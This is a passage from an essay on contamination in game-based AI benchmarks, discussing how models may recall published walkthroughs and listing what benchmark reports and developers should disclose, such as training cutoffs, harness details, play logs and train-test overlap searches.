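The September game can be used to compare A and B fairly, but a model trained the following spring may have discussion of the game in its training data. To compare that model with A, the tester needs another new game and has to run A again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn A.

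*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a test using a ten-room adventure that its author wrote from scratch in April, so models trained earlier couldn't have memorised the solution. Claude Opus 5 later became the first model to solve it with the author's harness. The author had already published articles on the subject by then, so a reader would need to know Opus 5's cutoff date and what those articles contained to rule out recall.

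### What a benchmark report should disclose

In the worked example, A and B both average 55 over the two games, so a single overall score can hide the differences that matter. To judge the overlap, a reader needs at least the following information.

| What to disclose | What a reader could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Each model's version and training cutoff, and each game's version and release date | B may have learned from guides to the matched game |
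| The source of the levels and the public guides to them | The "new" levels may be old ones with published solutions |
| The full prompt, the harness and any web access | One model may have had more help than the other |
| Each model's results on a quiz about each game | A may know far more about the famous game than B |
| Separate scores for each game, including first-time players' scores and how the tester recruited them | A's score drops by 30 points and B's by only 10 |
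| The number of runs, the uncertainty and any repeated or discarded runs | The 10-point lead may be luck |
| Logs of play | A may have used facts that the game hadn't revealed |
| Whether the developer trained the model on this game or similar ones | A may have had special preparation |

Some testers already publish parts of this. Epoch AI shows 90% confidence intervals for Earthborne Rangers and the scores of its best and average human players. ARC Prize records every AI run of ARC-AGI-3 with the model's reasoning, as it explains in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By contrast, Gerrits acknowledges that the models may have known walkthroughs of Zork, which is useful, but readers also need to know how much each model remembered.

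Only developers can supply the last item for closed models, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for such reporting. Developers should describe how they searched for overlap as well as what they found. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with similar meanings.

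That search leaves out the reference answers. For a game benchmark, developers should search for the solutions too, since a walkthrough may give them without repeating the wording of the task.

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) separates training on related tasks from training on the test items themselves. A report of game benchmark scores should make the same distinction, because "We did not train on the test levels" could be true of a model that trained on thousands of similar levels or on every public guide to the game.
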